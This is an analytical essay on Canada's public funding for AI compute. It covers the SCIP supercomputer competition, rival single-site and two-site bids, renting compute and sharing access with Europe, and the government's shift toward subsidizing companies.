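The Canada Foundation for Innovation's 2025 survey of national research facilities reported an average of 23 GPUs at eight facilities. *Update from the Data Working Group* (Aziz, 2026) lists this figure under equipment that facilities already have, so it isn't a measure of need. The facilities asked for a "significant expansion of GPU resources", without saying how large, and for shorter waits, especially for large jobs. The survey shows that these facilities have been working with modest numbers of GPUs, but it can't show that those numbers are enough.

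Use of the existing machines also suggests that most academic work needs many modest allocations. Rorqual's operators have split half of its H100s into slices because many jobs can't fill a whole chip, and the Dalhousie farming team won the equivalent of two and a half A100s. But this evidence has the same weakness, since researchers would also run small jobs if large ones were impractical. The Dais itself warned that a large government purchase could exceed real demand and leave machines underused.

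A large machine can serve both small and large projects. Operators can divide 5,000 GPUs among hundreds of small jobs one day and give 1,000 of those GPUs to a single group the next. They can't join Fir in Burnaby to Trillium in Toronto for one big training run, because the connection between the two cities is far too slow compared with the network inside a cluster. This favours putting new GPUs in one place, at least up to the size of Isambard-AI. It is a much weaker argument for a machine on the scale of Colossus 2, since a thousand small jobs would run just as well on a machine a hundredth of the size.

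## How the argument shaped federal funding, and the dispute over what to build

In its April 2024 budget, the federal government committed $2 billion over five years to computing power for Canada's researchers and AI companies. It has since enlarged two parts of the plan, and companies now stand to get more of the money than researchers. The main project for academics is SCIP, the program to build a public AI supercomputer. By early December 2026 the government hadn't announced a builder, and the Alliance and two universities had proposed quite different plans.

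### Where the money went

ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the original $2 billion this way:

| Part | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | up to $700 million | Help companies and their partners build commercial AI data centres |
| Public infrastructure | up to $1 billion | SCIP, a smaller secure facility for government and industry research, and up to $200 million for quick upgrades to existing public systems |
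| AI Compute Access Fund | up to $300 million | Subsidize companies' purchases of compute |

SCIP started with about $705 million of the public share. The November 2025 budget raised it to $925.6 million, according to *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026).

In the strategy's first commitment, the government promised Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, up to $240 million to buy compute at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The Logic reported that CoreWeave, a US firm, was building the data centre, so the compute would be in Canada but not Canadian-owned.

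The Alliance's $83.6 million agreement began in April 2025 and presumably draws on the $200 million for quick upgrades, since both have the same purpose. The Alliance set aside up to $40 million, about half, for what it calls rapid deployment of AI machines. Its *Accelerated AI Investments* lists the other projects for the same three years, including a pilot storage network, a prototype national data platform and support for research software. Hemmadi reported that ISED also awarded the Alliance $341 million in April 2025 under a separate program for research infrastructure.

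Seven institutions that already provided national computing services could apply for the rapid-deployment money. The University of Toronto won $40 million for equipment, plus $2.5 million over two years for staff and operations. Timothy Chan, an associate vice-president there, expected the new machine to triple Trillium's GPU capacity by spring 2026, according to BetaKit's *Feds commit $42.5 million to expand AI compute infrastructure*. That implies the equivalent of about 500 more H100s.

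Chan also said that training models with billions of parameters (weights) "was not possible before" in Canadian academia. This is an exaggeration, since a single H100 can train a model with about five billion weights.

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, went further and spoke of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, according to the University of Toronto's *AI compute infrastructure at U of T receives $42.5 million federal investment*. Five hundred H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in about 18 days. But developers now train models of that size on much more text. Following a common guideline of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, training would take about seven months on the same chips.

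SciNet (2025) expected to install the machine in the first half of 2026. In late August, SciNet's list of systems showed Trillium, with 252 GPUs, but still no new AI cluster. The list may have been out of date, but more likely the machine was late or not yet open to users.

### How much the advocates influenced the budget

The Dais published *Can Canada Compute* in March 2024, a month before the budget, and says the report helped inform the federal fund. This is plausible, since ISED later repeated the report's G7 ranking and gave reasons for the spending similar to the advocates'. In *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, ISED promises researchers the compute they need and says that more public capacity will help Canada keep its best AI scientists.

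These similarities show that officials found the advocates' arguments useful, but not that the arguments caused the spending. Departments often cite evidence they received after making a decision. Budgets also take months to prepare, so a report published in March could more easily have strengthened an existing proposal than started one. Sahrakorpi and colleagues had already documented the GPU shortage in 2021, and the UK had announced Isambard-AI in September 2023. Only internal documents from before and after the Dais report could show how much it mattered.

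The 2024 consultation is more likely to have influenced the details. It came too late to affect the total or lead to the Access Fund, which the budget had already announced. But ISED links the money for quick upgrades to participants' comments that new infrastructure would take time and that the shortage needed immediate attention.

The government clearly had reasons for spending beyond academics' needs. Half of the original $2 billion was for private data centres and companies' purchases, and the public half also has to serve industry.

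### What SCIP will pay for

ISED asked for preliminary proposals in February 2025 and closed the formal competition on June 1, 2026. The winner will design, build and run the supercomputer. ISED will separately choose an organization to run the program's national service layer, which will include user training and data services.

The builder can receive up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, if Parliament approves the money. A non-profit or a post-secondary institution must lead each bid, though companies can be partners. ISED's applicant guide requires Canadian organizations to own the core equipment or control it by contract. It allows foreign chips and leased machines, as long as foreign parties have little power to cut off access. Overheads such as administration, rent and utilities can normally take up no more than 15 percent of the money.

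ISED doesn't require bidders to match the federal money, but it expects them to seek provincial, municipal and private funding. Hemmadi reported that the operator may sell computing time to companies if it spends the revenue on expanding the system.

At the Alliance's 2025 rate of about $14,200 per H100 per year, $890 million would pay for roughly 9,000 H100s for seven years, which is more GPUs than Isambard-AI has and fewer than half as many as JUPITER. The estimate is rough because the builder will buy newer chips and may have to pay for a new building, and ISED warns that GPU prices have risen sharply.

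A machine of this size would provide about 110,000 RGU-years annually, more than five times the capacity of the national systems in the 2025 competition and more than three times the requests that the competition left unmet. The current shortage alone therefore can't justify SCIP's size, but growth in demand might. If requests rose by 56 percent a year, as GPU use did in the 2010s, they would exceed the combined capacity of the new and existing machines by 2028.

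The machine is unlikely to open before about September 2028, more than four years after the budget. Queen's University had expected results in late 2026, but McLauchlan reported that Solomon said in October the decision would come "early in the new year". ISED wants significant service about 18 months after the builder signs its agreement, which would be September 2028 even if the builder signs in March 2027. The UK opened Isambard-AI less than two years after announcing it.

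### One site or two

The Alliance wants one supercomputer on one site, with one organization in charge. In *AI sovereignty depends on scale and consistency*, the Alliance's chief executive, Ross, and board chair, Hamdullahpur, blamed the current system on funders' habit of dividing money among many sites. The resulting machines have different hardware, so researchers must learn each one separately and can't easily move work or data between them. Their argument about size is strong, because GPUs in different cities can't work together efficiently on a large training run.

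The Alliance also wants the facility to be publicly owned. In an August 2025 presentation, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Infrastructure*, it asked for sites it could buy or, if a public body owned them, lease for 99 years. Public ownership would make it easier to install the machine's successors in the same building, and no private landlord could raise the rent. But money spent on land and buildings would not be available for GPUs.

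The same presentation claimed that rival proposals probably covered only one or two of the three things the money had to pay for: the site, the computers, and the user services with a data platform. ISED has since moved most user services into a separate contract, which weakens that argument. ISED adopted the Alliance's idea of linking the new machine to the existing national systems, but it lets bidders use more than one site.

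Ross and Hamdullahpur also recommended that an independent, pan-Canadian public organization run the facility. The Alliance fits that description and has publicly expressed interest in SCIP. Even if another group builds the machine, the Alliance would be a natural choice for the service contract, since it already manages national accounts and has support staff across the country.

Simon Fraser University and Queen's University have jointly applied to build two supercomputers. *Queen’s and Simon Fraser University partner to strengthen Canada’s supercomputing capabilities* (Rideout, 2026) dates their agreement to March 2026. Kingston Daily reported that they intend to put one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in Kingston, Ontario, and a top-25 system in British Columbia. The Université de Sherbrooke joined the collaboration in June, bringing expertise in quantum computing.

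This bid has practical advantages. Simon Fraser already runs Fir, so the group has recent experience installing and operating a large GPU system. Bell Canada would lead the work to design, build, finance and maintain the Kingston building, according to The Queen's Journal's *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke to advance national supercomputing system*. That could speed up construction and leave more public money for chips at the start, although Bell will presumably want a return on its investment. A second site could also keep working when the first shuts down for repairs.

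Two machines at those ranks would probably cost more than SCIP can pay. At Fir's speed per chip on the TOP500 test, 9,000 H100s would reach about 280 petaflops. Isambard-AI came 11th in 2025 with 216.5 petaflops, and the Canadian machines would also have to compete with systems other countries install by 2028. A top-ten place is also a poor goal for an AI machine because the test uses 64-bit arithmetic, and a builder might have to give up some AI performance to rank higher.

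The number of sites matters less than the size of the largest machine. If the Kingston system had 7,000 of the 9,000 GPUs, researchers would lose little by having the rest in British Columbia. An even split would be harder to defend, because it would halve the largest possible training run.

### Renting and sharing

The government could also rent compute for academics. Cloud providers can supply GPUs without a new building, and researchers can switch to newer chips instead of using the same ones for seven years. Renting would also avoid the risk of idle machines that the Dais warned about. The Alliance has tried a small version of this, a pilot portal through which researchers can use commercial and community clouds, according to its *2025–2026 Corporate Plan*.

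Cost is the main objection to renting GPUs for work that keeps them busy all year. The Alliance's rate for an H100 comes to about $1.60 an hour, and commercial clouds have usually charged more. Rented capacity is also hard to find at the moment. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (quoted in Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). Renting makes more sense for short bursts of work, or as a stopgap until the new supercomputer opens.

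Sharing with allies would help most with very large jobs. When Canada joined the European supercomputer program in October 2026, its researchers and businesses gained the right to apply for time on JUPITER, in Germany. The network also has 13 other supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that offer AI computing and support. A job that would take a month on all of Fir's GPUs would take less than a day on the whole of JUPITER. If only a few Canadian groups need runs of that size, using JUPITER would be cheaper than building a comparable machine in Canada.

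But the right to apply doesn't guarantee any computing time. Canadians will compete with scientists from across Europe, and groups with sensitive health records may be unable to send them abroad. Solomon told BetaKit that Canada was open to adding its own supercomputer to the European network, which might let Europeans use some of its time too. Access to JUPITER weakens the argument for building an enormous Canadian machine, but it will do little to shorten the queues for everyday work.

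### Whether adoption should come first

Another objection is that Canada's main problem is that few businesses use AI. Much of the evidence comes from ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government released in June 2026. In the year to mid-2025, 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to make products or deliver services, according to Statistics Canada. In an international survey, Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. The strategy calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" and aims to raise business adoption to 60 percent by 2034.

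A university supercomputer would do little about any of this. A small manufacturer can use an existing model through a commercial service, and is more likely to need trained staff than its own GPUs. Any economic returns would have to come from research that leads to new products, and even then the profits might go abroad. The strategy says that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere." The hardware also ages quickly, so the machine may be obsolete before it pays off commercially.

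Advocates can reasonably reply that SCIP is mainly for research, and that low adoption among manufacturers doesn't show whether a chemist has enough GPUs. The adoption figures are also from mid-2025 and already old. Students who learn to train and test models on public machines may later help businesses adopt AI, and the cost is modest, at about $127 million a year, or $3 per Canadian.

The objection is strong against anyone who promises that the supercomputer will soon raise productivity, because the government's target of a 3 percent increase in GDP depends on companies using AI, which public GPUs can affect only indirectly. The objection is much weaker against the claim that researchers are short of GPUs. However, SCIP would cost more than three times as much each year as meeting all the unmet requests from 2025, so its advocates need to show what the extra capacity would achieve.

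### The turn towards companies

The June 2026 strategy still promises a "world-leading supercomputer" by 2031, but it also adds $700 million to the AI Compute Access Fund. This brings the fund to $1 billion, more than the federal government is offering the supercomputer's builder. Academics can't apply to the fund, which is for Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees that have revenue or have raised a substantial round of investment.

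By November 26 the fund had committed more than $118 million to 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026). That day the government raised the share of compute costs it pays from 67 to 80 percent for companies that use Canadian-owned providers. It pays at most half for companies that use foreign providers. The higher rate should help Canadian providers win customers, and it may keep some companies from competing with academics for time on the public supercomputer.

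In the 2026 budget, released in early November, the federal government went further and promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. Boston Consulting Group estimates that Canada now has 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity. At Fir's rate of power use per GPU, 9,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts.

The government plans to offer financial guarantees and agree to buy future capacity rather than build the data centres itself. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the $2 billion strategy, told Scott that the pledge addressed a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Data-centre developers need large, reliable customers before they can borrow, so they prefer established foreign firms to Canadian start-ups. A government guarantee would make the start-ups safer customers.

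Guarantees may cost the government little if the companies pay their bills, so the pledge doesn't necessarily take money from researchers. But it could make their supercomputer more expensive, because its builder will be buying GPUs and electrical equipment at the same time as the government-backed data centres.
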